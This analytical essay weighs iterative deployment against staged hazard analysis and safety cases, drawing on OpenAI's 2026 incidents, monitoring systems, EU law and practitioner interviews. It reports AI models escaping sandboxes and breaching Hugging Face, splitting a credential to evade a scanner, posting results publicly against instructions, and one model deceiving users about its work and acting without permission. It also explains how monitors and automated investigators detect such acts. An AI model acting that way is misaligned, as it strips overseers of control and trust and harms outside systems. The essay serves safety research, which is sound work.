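*On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes an earlier OpenAI statement of the reasoning. The company used to expect artificial general intelligence, AI with broadly human abilities, to arrive in a single jump. Developers who expect a jump can only practise for it, and they treat existing systems more cautiously than their apparent power warrants. OpenAI later came to expect a series of increasingly useful systems. On that view, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, and gradual release also gives society time to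 adapt.

This reasoning holds only if each model fails in ways similar to the last, perhaps somewhat more seriously. OpenAI's model for long tasks is a partial counterexample. Its predecessors stopped when they reached the limits of the sandbox, so OpenAI could have observed them for years without learning much about a successor that kept going.

OpenAI traces the strategy to GPT-2, an early language model. Altman (2026), who heads the company, recalls in *Our principles* that OpenAI was nervous about releasing the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) because it did not know how they would affect society. He now calls the worry misplaced, but says it led OpenAI to discover iterative deployment. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, disputes this history. According to The Decoder, he replied that the gradual release of GPT-2 already followed the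 same philosophy, and that many safety experts valued its caution given what people knew at the time. His point is fair, because a precaution may prove unnecessary and still have been reasonable, particularly if the developer relaxes it as evidence arrives.

Altman presents iterative deployment as one of OpenAI's safety strategies. He also says the company must make its systems safe, should err on the side of caution when uncertain, and may sometimes have to give users less freedom in exchange for more resilience.

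The best evidence for the strategy is the July 2026 account of the model for long tasks. OpenAI first gave a limited group of employees access and monitored the model. When it behaved in ways that the existing tests had missed, the company paused access and built new tests from the failures. It also trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks and added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions and can stop the session. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be low in severity.

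OpenAI was assessing its own work and acknowledges that a replay does not exactly reproduce the original situation. Still, the account shows a developer using failures that occurred in use to improve its tests and controls. This happened before public release, so the account does not establish that the public has to be exposed to the hazards first.

OpenAI revised its practice over the following months. In August it slowed some of its most advanced training. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the slowdown to a security incident in July and early signs of dangerous hacking ability in a coming model. OpenAI wrote in its newsletter that it was now applying safeguards earlier in training, not only when preparing models for release. In September, according to The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*, Altman said that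 AI companies' older safety frameworks had concentrated on deploying finished models, and that attention had to shift to development. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any run of reinforcement learning (a form of training by feedback) on the most advanced models.

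By November the revised scheme had three stages: research, use by employees and use by the public. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage, and recommends training the most advanced models without live internet access. OpenAI published it on 18 November, the same day Altman defended iterative deployment at a New York Times conference. He said that facing reality was the only known way to make the technology safe, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026). TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe* reports that he also called for more caution across the industry.

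OpenAI has therefore kept the principle but placed more checks before a model's first contact with the outside world. In *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November), it also argued for limits on how capable superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, becomes relative to people. Setting such a limit is anticipation in Wildavsky's sense, because people have to choose it before a system passes it.

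### Four conditions for learning from failure

Learning from failure is a sound strategy when failures are small, visible, reversible and followed by repair. After a large failure, there may be nobody able to use the lesson. Developers cannot learn from a failure they never notice. If the damage is permanent, the lesson helps only later users, and only if the developers repair the system. A crash in a photo-editing program usually meets all four conditions, because the user sees it, restarts the program and installs a fix a week later. Failures of AI systems that act through tools are less likely to meet them.

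A company that hopes to learn from failures needs them to be small. A chatbot's wrong answer does no damage until someone acts on it, whereas an assistant that can send mail acts by itself, in every customer's mailbox. If it handles 20 million messages a day and misdirects one in 100,000, it makes 200 such errors daily. An attacker who finds wording that works on the assistant can send it to all the customers at once. Permissions can limit the damage, but the company has to set them before the failure occurs. In one of OpenAI's replays, the model issued a command to stop every process it had permission to stop on one machine. The command timed out by luck, but the permissions would have confined its effect anyway.

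Some failures would be too harmful to accept, however much we learned from them. Altman has argued that AI's benefits justify accepting some harm, according to Stanciuc's *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"* (2026). But Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat* reports that he also said a 10 percent chance of AI destroying humanity by the end of the decade would be unacceptable. In *Our principles*, Altman discusses models that could make it easier to create a new pathogen, and calls for defences that would work against any pathogen. Society would need to prepare those defences before an outbreak.

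**Visible.** Tools can make failures easier to see. A mail server, for example, records every message it sends, but the record does not show which messages were mistakes. A thief who receives the clinic letters has no reason to report it, and the patient who never learns of a new dose may not notice anything wrong. Long sequences of actions are even harder to judge because each step can look acceptable. OpenAI describes a model that split a login credential into two pieces so that a security scanner would not recognise it. This purpose was explicit in the model's written reasoning, where a monitor could find it. But Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has warned that monitoring written reasoning may become less effective as models do more of their computation without writing it out, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

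A company can withdraw a model in minutes, but withdrawing it does not reverse what the model has already done. During an internal test, OpenAI's model published a result on a public website after OpenAI had told it to post results only on an internal channel. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other people had already seen it, and six successive record-breaking entries in a public competition cited it. The leak did little harm because the result was a faster way to train a small language model, but letters from a clinic would have spread just as easily. Designers can make some actions reversible in advance, for instance by holding each outgoing message for ten minutes so that the user can cancel it, though this does not help if the user discovers the mistake the next day.

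Finding a hazard in a built system helps only if the company then repairs it. OpenAI's record offers some evidence that companies do. Altman called the July security incident the company's "biggest single redirection" in safeguards and policy, as Mint reports, and Brockman said that the company moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work, according to TheWrap. A company has strong reasons to act after a severe, public incident, but not when bad summaries appear a few at a time, especially if the repair would make a popular product less convenient. Repairs can also be too narrow. If the assistant obeys an instruction in a newsletter's footer and the company adds a filter for footers, an attacker can move the instruction to a calendar invitation.

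The company can meet the conditions more easily in a trial than in a public release. To study the missing doses, it could run the model on old letters and have a pharmacist compare each summary with the original. No patient would rely on the results, the pharmacist would see the omissions, and the developers could correct the model before anyone used it. They could test the sending function in the same way, with invented letters and dummy addresses. But a trial covers only the letters and attacks that its organisers include, and OpenAI concedes that test conditions will never perfectly match actual use.

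## The case for repeating the analysis at every stage

Before the e-mail company has a model, it can ensure that incoming mail never determines who receives the clinic letters. But it needs a model to learn which doses the summaries leave out. A single analysis therefore comes too late for the first hazard or too early for the second. The third position is to start the analysis at the concept stage and revise it as new facts become available.

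The strict form of the position also requires that someone analyse the hazards of each stage before it begins, because work before release can itself cause harm. In a trial among the company's staff, the system sends real e-mail, and a model in training may reach computers that its developers never meant it to access. Developers who see this work as preparation for a single decision about release have little reason to look for such hazards.

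### What an analyst can know at each stage

In the sequence of analyses that the Department of Defense standard sets out, engineers carry the results of each one into the next. For the e-mail assistant, the sequence might look like this:

| Analysis | What the analyst can examine | A possible finding | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary | Purpose, users, rough design, accidents in similar products | A summary could leave out a change of dose | How often this would happen |
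| Subsystem | Each component, including the trained model | The model omits doses more often when the letter puts them in a table | Whether another component would catch the error |
| System | The connected components | The calendar copies the faulty summary into a daily reminder | How patients would respond to the reminder |
| Operating and support | Procedures, users, maintenance and, later, logs | Support staff restore an old backup, and last year's reminders return | What new uses customers will find |

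Engineers keep the findings in a hazard log, a running record of each hazard and what they have done about it. The entry for the missing dose has no error rate at first, but the developers can already see from it that they need to collect test letters and book a pharmacist's time. Once the model exists, they measure the error rate and add it to the entry. The system analysis then shows that the calendar makes each error worse. If the rate is still too high, the company can launch without summaries of medical letters.

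A new version of a language model may have abilities the old one lacked, which is rarely true of a replacement fuel pump. The company therefore has to repeat the subsystem and system analyses whenever it changes models, even if its own code stays the same.

*What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) suggests that the model's own developers could also state, before training it, how much computing they expect to use, whether the data include biological sequences, and how they will guard against deliberately corrupted data. They could also predict the model's abilities and whether it will approach a danger threshold. Even a wrong prediction is useful, because if a partly trained model is much more capable than its developers predicted, they know that their hazard analysis assumed a less capable model and needs to be revised.

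International guidance increasingly follows the same sequence. The second Singapore Consensus on AI safety research (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) groups ten principles for AI agents by stage. Limiting an agent's permissions belongs to design, adversarial testing comes before deployment, and the ability to interrupt the agent belongs to operation. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, and they found some of the principles much easier to put into practice than others.

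### Safety cases that begin before training

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, and other industries later adopted them. AI researchers began working seriously on safety cases in 2024. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that these researchers have left out much of the original method.

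In older industries, engineers start the safety case at the beginning of development and maintain it until they take the system out of service. Feakins and colleagues say that AI researchers mostly start with a finished model, then argue that it is safe to release because tests have revealed no serious danger. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) proposes one of the main frameworks they criticise, which is meant for showing that an AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. One type of argument in the framework is that the system is incapable of causing one. The framework focuses on deployment decisions, though Clymer and colleagues note that developers could adapt it to decide whether to continue training.

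Feakins and colleagues draw a comparison with aviation. Manufacturers test what happens when a bird strikes a propeller, but nobody considers an aircraft safe merely because it did not crash during tests. The argument that it is safe also depends on engineering decisions throughout development. The comparison is a fair criticism of relying only on final tests. But AI developers have no equivalent of aerodynamics, so the argument that a language model is safe will have to rely more on tests than the argument for a propeller does.

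However, some evidence is available only early. Feakins and colleagues suggest that managers should consider the dangers of a new architecture before developing it, such as one that would make a model more capable but its reasoning harder to follow. A test before release can show that monitors have too little written reasoning to read, but by then fixing this may require training a different model.

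The paper illustrates the whole process with a model that could help someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon:

1. The developers trace the ability to the pre-training data, which Feakins and colleagues consider too large to clean completely.
2. They train the model on people's judgements of its answers. This reduces harmful answers but does not eliminate them.
3. They add deliberative alignment, a further form of safety training, to reduce the remaining risk.
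4. A named "risk owner" decides whether to accept what is left or spend more on reducing it.

The second step can also create a hazard, because training on people's judgements may make a model more likely to flatter them. The risk owner has to consider this too. A log kept throughout development makes such side effects easier to notice than tests at the end do.

The example moves on from the data rather quickly. Under the order of preference for safeguards, the developers should first show why they could not remove more of the dangerous material. Bengio and colleagues list better filters for pre-training data among their research priorities. They also say that careful selection of training data is currently the hardest safeguard for others to remove once a developer publishes a model's weights.

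Feakins and colleagues also object to other researchers' proposal for a separate "pretraining safety case", because it would divide a process whose parts affect one another. A developer can meet this objection and still decide at each stage whether to continue, by keeping one safety argument across all the stages. The people approving release would then know what the people approving training assumed.

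### What developers name before training and check afterwards

The leading AI companies do name some hazards in advance. Their safety frameworks list dangerous capabilities, set thresholds for them and attach safeguards to each threshold. Anthropic calls its thresholds AI Safety Levels, and Google DeepMind calls its own Critical Capability Levels. Between them, the lists cover computer hacking, the automation of AI research and help with making weapons.

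Companies can check whether a model has reached a threshold only by running it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared the companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). It found that they typically scheduled evaluations during training, before deployment and after deployment, and that they set conditions for halting if safeguards were inadequate. The comparison describes the policies as of early 2025, and companies have revised them since.

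The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires a model that reaches the High threshold to have sufficient safeguards before deployment. A model that reaches the Critical threshold also needs them during development, even if the company never intends to release it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, identified Astra as the first model the company had designated Critical, for its hacking ability, so the stricter rule had no designated model to apply to before that summer.

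Thresholds of this kind tighten controls only after a model gets a high score, so the test that produces the score runs under the old controls. Developers have to give a model tasks to find out how capable it is, and a realistic test of hacking may need computers and a network. They must therefore analyse the hazards of the test before they know its result.

### The Hugging Face incident and the pauses

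In July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's research systems escaped their sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The harm occurred during OpenAI's internal work, so a check at release would have come too late.

OpenAI first paused using its most advanced models in research clusters for any work in which they could run code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed this work item by item and resumed some of it under new controls. For two weeks, it also stopped reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to deploy. It kept its largest planned training run on hold while it tested safeguards on smaller runs.

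During these pauses, OpenAI isolated risky work more strictly from the internet and its other networks, removed shared services that might be vulnerable, and reduced the permissions that remained switched on. It also began to apply its main alignment techniques, which train a model to behave as intended, at more stages of training.

The largest change was in monitoring. OpenAI had previously monitored mainly internal deployments and its most advanced training runs, and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. In the new system, detectors examine a model's internal activity as it produces each token (a word or part of a word) and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which examine the whole sequence of actions. If an alert suggests a serious breach, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Help Net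 Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the system adds about 20 percent to the computing needed to run the models it monitors.

OpenAI later replayed the July activity through the new system. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. That would have left plenty of time to stop them. But the replay was an easy test, because OpenAI designed the system after studying this incident.

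In another incident in September, a model in training found a gap in the network restrictions and reached the live internet. The monitor flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. Containment had failed again, although detection had improved. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models.

OpenAI also stopped a model at the last stage before release. Thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. The model also went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission. The company cancelled the release but hoped to give the same base model more reinforcement learning and use it for later versions. The check before release thus produced requirements for another round of training,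 as repeated analysis is meant to do.

### Safety cases for training runs

In September, OpenAI proposed safety documents for reinforcement learning runs. Ideally, these would amount to a safety case. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability, which makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

The proposed safety case covers alignment training, containment and monitoring. The alignment work includes finding and repairing training tasks that let a model earn a high score without doing what its developers intended. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* adds that automated graders should not see the model's written reasoning. If they did, training might teach the model to write reasoning that scores well, which would make a monitor that reads it after release less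 reliable. Developers therefore have to protect the monitor's reliability while they are still training the model.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, describes more specific rules for making decisions. Someone from another team must write a dissent that looks for flaws in the safety case and independently estimates the risk. The training team must respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. The leaders of a run are also answerable for its safety in their performance reviews.

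OpenAI limited the guidelines to reinforcement learning. The Indian Express notes that they do not cover internal or external deployment, so other reviews have to cover the other stages. Thezvi called the list far better than existing practice if OpenAI carried it out in full, but he doubted that it would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI, and he worried about listing risks one by one. He also wanted OpenAI to count an attempt to misbehave as an incident even when a safeguard stopped it. Counting blocked attempts would particularly help a staged analysis, because a blocked attempt in training is an early warning for the next stage.

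By 18 November, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour during training. It relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring in the research stage, when it knows least about a model's behaviour. Alignment and controls built into the product matter more as the model gains wider access. The company also has teams of its strongest models try to escape the research environment, to find gaps before a training run exposes them.

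Outsiders also began to examine some of this work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Another assessor, Apollo Research, will examine whether training rewarded models for working against their developers and whether OpenAI could detect such behaviour.

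Thezvi argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI's arrangement with embedded evaluators falls short of Altman's September pledge to give assessors the same access as employees. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a finding, Apollo may disclose that refusal.

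At the end of November, OpenAI's leaders proposed that all companies should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set level of capability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that they would base the levels partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. Developers can measure perplexity during pre-training, so it could trigger a review earlier than a test of the finished model could. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the figures are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning, so a model could become more dangerous without reaching the level that triggers a review.

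### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act (2024) makes repeated analysis a legal duty for high-risk AI systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants. Article 9 describes risk management as a continuous process throughout a system's life. Providers must identify known and foreseeable risks, consider foreseeable misuse, and update their analysis with information gathered while the system is in use. They must first eliminate or reduce risks through design, as far as is technically feasible, then add protective measures, and then provide information and training for users. This order is similar to the one in the American military standard.

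An amending law has postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The office version of the e-mail assistant would probably not count as high-risk, but it might if the company marketed it for managing a parent's medicines.

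Providers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since 2 August 2025. A provider whose model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training uses more than a certain amount of computation, must evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The risks include those arising from development. The provider must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass the computing threshold, and it may know this before training ends.

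None of this requires developers to get a licence before training a model. The Act generally excludes research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market or enters use, so a regulator may first see the early analysis long after the decisions it was meant to inform. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet European and Californian rules, similarly applies to models that OpenAI has released, and to internal use in some cases where a model might circumvent oversight. OpenAI's voluntary proposal for training runs therefore applies earlier than this framework.

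### Who can stop a stage

A company that repeats an analysis has more chances to act on it, but may produce more documents instead. Engineers call this "paper safety", in which a safety case merely confirms a decision that managers have already made. Feakins and colleagues discuss this danger in connection with Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who has criticised safety cases for their effect on people's thinking and would rather have developers collect evidence than argue that a system is safe. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence throughout development. That answers the objection in principle, but a team under pressure to launch can still collect only favourable evidence.

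The written dissent in OpenAI's proposal is a more practical answer because it makes someone responsible for finding flaws. It works only if that person has time to examine the evidence and does not depend on the training team for promotion.

Postponement is harder to spot, because each delay can look sensible. At the concept stage, the e-mail company says it cannot measure missing doses without a model. After training, the developers expect the application to catch them. The application team leaves the question to the staff trial. Hardly any staff receive letters from a clinic, so the company decides to watch the logs after launch, having analysed the hazard four times without acting on it.

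To prevent this, someone must have the authority to stop the stage and a date by which to decide. Advice alone may not be enough. At the American missile silo, the safety engineer advised against the test, but the staff went ahead. In OpenAI's 2025 framework, an internal safety group made recommendations that the company's leaders could approve or reject. The September proposal is stronger because it gives the head of safety a veto.

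The people with vetoes still work for the company that wants the model. OpenAI reorganised its safety teams in the summer of 2026 and placed them under a vice president responsible for both research and safety, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models. This may well involve safety staff sooner, but it also makes one executive answerable both for advancing the models and for restraining their development. Thezvi would also give a veto to the board and technical staff.

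Competition makes a veto harder to use. OpenAI says that its pause put it at a disadvantage and that it did not know whether other laboratories applied comparable standards. According to InfoCom, Anthropic delayed pre-training of new advanced models by six weeks and described the decision as unrelated to any security incident. So companies can stop work at an early stage, although OpenAI's best-known pauses came after models had misbehaved. Those pauses show that the company will respond to an incident, but it is harder to stop work because of a written safety case when nobody has yet observed the danger.

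OpenAI's automatic pause helps because it takes effect when nobody makes a decision. The e-mail company could set a similar default for doses missing from its summaries. Its hazard log would list the person who must approve the summaries, the highest error rate that person will accept, and the deadline for showing that the model meets it. If the deadline passed without that evidence, the assistant would launch without summaries of medical letters.

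## How unclear risks lead developers to add safeguards late

The e-mail company can write a firm log entry for missing doses because everyone agrees that patients need to know their dose, and a pharmacist can count the omissions. Suppose one of its designers also worries that people who let the assistant answer their mail may gradually stop thinking about what the messages say. The company has no error rate for that, and some of the designer's colleagues would not call it an error. Developers often leave such worries until a product is in use, perhaps because they cannot build a safeguard against a danger that nobody has been able to state.

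### Ambiguous and elusive risks

A risk can be ambiguous, elusive, or both. It is ambiguous when people disagree about what counts as harm or what evidence would show it. It is elusive when it is hard to find because it is rare, arises only when components interact, appears only when a model gains a new ability, or does not show up in tests.

The risk that an assistant leaks customer data is unambiguous. The customer, the company and a regulator would all call a leak a loss, and an investigator could confirm it by comparing the mail server's records with the user's instructions. The risk can still be elusive, because the leak may depend on one hidden line in one newsletter among millions.

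The risk that "the assistant weakens its users' judgement" is ambiguous. A manager who no longer reads routine invoices may have lost a useful habit or been spared a chore. Even people who agree that this is a loss may disagree about how to interpret the evidence. If users correct fewer drafts, they may have stopped checking, or the drafts may have improved.

The same risk is also hard to notice, because a decline in judgement takes months and looks like ordinary work. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) describes failures that seem plausible, spread across several parts of a system, build up over time and weaken people's ability to notice errors. It uses the term "calibration debt" for a growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much they have reason to. A user who has approved 200 good drafts will probably skim the next one, and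 the gap may go unnoticed until a draft is wrong about something important. A test that scores one answer at a time would miss this change in the user. The article offers a framework and no measurements of its own, but it cites experiments in which people often accepted incorrect AI recommendations.

Ambiguity holds up a hazard analysis earlier than elusiveness does. In STPA, analysts begin by choosing the losses they want to prevent, which they cannot do while they disagree about what a loss is. The assistant's designers, for example, cannot write a constraint about judgement until they decide what they want to protect. With an elusive risk, analysts can write a constraint, as the designers did for recipients, and run into difficulty only when they look for the ways the hazard could arise.

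### From a vague worry to a late filter

At a concept meeting, a designer might say that an email assistant could make users careless, and a colleague might reply that people will buy it so that they can give routine mail less attention. Both have a point, but if the meeting moves on and nobody records a hazard, analysts have nothing to turn into a safety constraint. The designers then compare designs without a constraint to meet.

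The company still needs a way to tell whether the assistant works, so it fills the specification with measurable targets. One might be the share of drafts that users send unchanged. To raise that share, the developers move the original letter to a separate screen, where it no longer slows people down. But users who have stopped reading will also send drafts unchanged, so the target rewards the behaviour that worried the designer.

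A year later, a user approves a reply that confirms the wrong dose of a medicine. The company can now state the hazard, which is that users can approve important messages without checking them. At the concept stage, it could simply have kept the letter beside the draft. By now it has trained the model, built the interface and taught its customers to work quickly, so it adds a filter that looks for medical words, trains the model to express more doubt, and monitors how quickly people click "approve".

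*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) reports that the developers of an American healthcare model, which helped allocate care to high-risk patients, were explicitly concerned about bias. They needed a measure of how ill each patient was and used the cost of the patient's care. Black patients in the United States spend far less on healthcare than others with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The developers were right to worry about bias but did not see that their measure of illness hid it. A written constraint that equally ill patients must receive equal scores would have given someone a reason to question the use of costs.

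In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), Heidy Khlaaf argues that AI developers often treat a system as safe if it does what they intended. Safety engineers also ask what harm a system could do while meeting its specification. For a self-driving car, an ordinary requirement is to choose the correct lane before a turn. Khlaaf's matching safety requirement is that the car must not cross a lane boundary if this would make another road user, travelling at a legal speed, accelerate, brake or corner at more than two metres per second squared. Engineers can design to that limit, whereas drivers could disagree about what counts as an inconsiderate lane change.

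Developers also add safeguards late when a risk is hard to spot. They may already have a constraint in place but not know that their system can break it. OpenAI had put its model for long tasks in a sandbox before it discovered how persistently the model would try to get out. More debate about definitions would not have revealed that persistence.

### What practitioners say delays them

Competition, cost, lack of a method and divided responsibility could each delay safeguards even when everyone understands the risk. Two interview studies help to compare these explanations with the explanation that unclear risks cause the delay.

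*From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 30 people at six companies who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning. The interviewees had no shared definition of such a risk. Some started with harm to users or marginalised groups, others with breaches of human rights or of their company's published principles. A product manager said that sociologists think about harm while engineers often think about failure. The researchers conclude that teams without a common language can be slower to identify and assess risks. But many interviewees valued loose definitions for new technologies, because a strict one might exclude a harm that nobody had yet encountered.

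One interviewee, a research scientist, said that some remedies for unfair treatment require detailed data about social groups, but many datasets were collected for other purposes and lack it. The scientist said the team might have guided data collection better if it had known about this need beforehand.

The same interviewees described many other causes of delay, which could affect even safeguards against well-defined risks. Product teams earned credit for launches, and some companies made ethical review optional. One research manager described having a month to create a dataset for testing a product. A product manager could not tell whether researchers or product managers were responsible for checking that a test dataset was representative.

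Lee, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Perils of Agency*, interviewed 35 developers from different product teams at IBM. All of them built AI agents, which use tools and carry out tasks in several steps. The developers ranked risks to their own products, then worked through the causes, consequences and safeguards for one risk their team had tried to reduce. They described the following obstacles:

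| Obstacle | Developers who raised it (of 35) |
|---|---|
| Safeguards add engineering work | 22 |
| The risk seems to belong to another team, or to nobody | 15 |
| Safeguards make the agent less useful | 12 |
| Other business priorities come first | 10 |
| There is too little time | 9 |
| Guidance and established practice are lacking | 9 |
| Hype obscures what agents can really do | 8 |

The numbers are counts of developers who mentioned each obstacle, not measures of how much delay it caused. Developers mentioned engineering work far more often than any other obstacle. Only the last two rows are directly about unclear risks, and lack of guidance also supports the view that developers need a better method. Neither study measured competition between companies, though the pressure to launch may partly reflect it.

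The rankings are also evidence against a simple link between unclear risks and delay. Some developers gave a risk higher priority because nobody fully understood how to reduce it. One did so for leaks of proprietary data, since an agent can reveal information in many unpredictable ways. Another developer postponed dealing with the risk that an agent would exploit its users' trust, which is much closer to the worry about judgement. This developer said the risk was not urgent for current business goals, so the example fits the rival explanation as well as it fits the idea that developers delay more when the harm is vague than when the remedy is uncertain.

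The developers generally put risks to the product and the business ahead of wider risks, such as those to jobs and end users' privacy. Exposing private data is among the clearest harms software can cause, so ambiguity cannot explain why they gave privacy lower priority.

The choice of interviewees probably affected the answers. Only two of the 30 people in the earlier study were engineers, and specialists in ethics spend much of their time discussing what counts as harm. The IBM developers have to build and maintain the safeguards, so they see the work involved. All of them had also acted on risks in their products, so their answers don't cover teams that had done nothing.

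### Whether ambiguity causes the delay

Stating a hazard clearly does not guarantee an early safeguard, because people have neglected many hazards that they understood. Kroll and colleagues argue that such neglect is the usual pattern in major disasters. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, some people at NASA and its contractors knew that its rubber seals could fail. Business pressure led Boeing to suppress safety work on a new subsystem of the 737 MAX.

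Developers do not always neglect ambiguous risks. *Brainrot* (2026), which argues that developers overlook addiction and the loss of skills, reports that discrimination and hate speech have always been a primary safety concern for generative AI. Yet people disagree about fairness at least as much as about judgement. The law may explain part of the difference, because it can prohibit certain treatment before philosophers agree on a definition of fairness. In Lee and colleagues' study, 11 developers ranked risks partly by the consequences of not complying with regulation.

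The two interview studies rely on people's accounts of their work. They show that ambiguity accompanies delay and give some reason to think that it slows the identification of risks, but they do not show that it causes late safeguards. Neglect of safety work may itself leave risks unclear, since a team with no time or reward for such work is unlikely to define a difficult risk. To show that ambiguity causes delay, researchers would need to follow projects with similar budgets and deadlines, but with risks defined more clearly in some than in others, and record when each team stated a hazard and when it built the safeguard.

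Developers probably add safeguards late both because the risks are unclear and because they lack the staff or authority to act sooner. Lee and colleagues found that developers struggled to justify safeguards because the benefits were abstract and the costs tangible. When a risk is vaguely worded, a manager deciding whether to delay a launch knows how many days the safeguard will take but not what it will prevent. Defining the risk more clearly would make the comparison fairer, but it would not add engineers to the team or give anyone the authority to delay the launch.

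### Starting from a loss that is hard to measure

An early analysis of an ambiguous risk has to begin with what people value. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, examined whether STPA could cover losses beyond death, injury and damage to property. They applied it to three systems:

- a warning system under design in the Netherlands that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, in premature babies;
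- a program under development in Canada that adjusts insulin doses for people with diabetes without a human decision each time;
- image generators that artists use to sketch storyboards for videos.

The researchers drew three control diagrams for each system, covering parts of its development and use. They consulted developers and published work. For the image generators, they also held eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants. The losses they listed included an infant's death, a patient's loss of comfort and autonomy, and an artist's loss of creativity.

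The sepsis analysis shows that an analyst can look for mistakes while the team is still choosing the data. The system is meant to warn doctors before they suspect an infection, but the team might choose variables that already reflect a doctor's suspicion. A model trained on those variables could score well in tests and still give its warnings too late.

The diagram also led the researchers to ask whether a doctor could ignore a warning or had to act on it. If the hospital made the warnings binding, the system would control the doctor's decision instead of informing it. Asking this turns part of a vague concern about professional judgement into a question about who has authority, which the hospital can answer before it installs the system.

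The researchers used the three cases to write PHASE, a guide for analysts with no training in system safety. Four graduate students tried an early draft, and their comments helped make the wording clearer. The case studies show that people can apply STPA to these losses, but such a small trial cannot show that ordinary development teams would find the important hazards or act on them. None of the three systems was an AI agent. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that the analysts' values affect the result and that the method takes time and expertise. It cannot settle disagreements about harm, but it does make people discuss them at the start.

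The e-mail company could apply the same approach to its designer's worry, starting with a narrower loss in which a user sends a message they would have rejected if they had read the original letter. The hazard is that a user can approve an important reply without seeing the text it depends on. For messages about medicine or money, a constraint could require the assistant to show the relevant passage and let the user choose the answer before it writes a draft. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend similar measures for high-stakes systems, including a field where users justify the decision in their own words.

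The company could then give paid testers drafts with deliberate errors and compare the share they catch in the first week with the share they catch in the third month. A fall would suggest that the testers had begun to rely too much on the assistant.

This still leaves out part of the original worry, such as whether people become worse at writing difficult letters themselves. The company should keep that part in the hazard log as an open question with a review date. Otherwise the developers may improve the error-catching score and believe they have protected judgement as a whole, much as the healthcare developers treated cost as a measure of illness.

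### Drawing an operating envelope

The narrower constraint works only if the company knows what kinds of mail the assistant will handle. An operating envelope states the conditions and uses a system is designed for. A self-driving car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may be unsafe in a city or in snow, so its engineers say where and when it may drive.

Khlaaf proposes the same practice for AI in general. She argues that nobody can properly assess a general-purpose model without an envelope, because such a model has too many possible applications and therefore too many risks. Aviation regulators approve a particular aircraft design under stated requirements rather than trying to certify a generic vehicle for every purpose, and Khlaaf sees no reason to start with generic certification in AI.

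Her version of the envelope covers:

- the application;
- the people involved, including those whose data the system uses;
- the routes by which information enters the system and affects the outside world;
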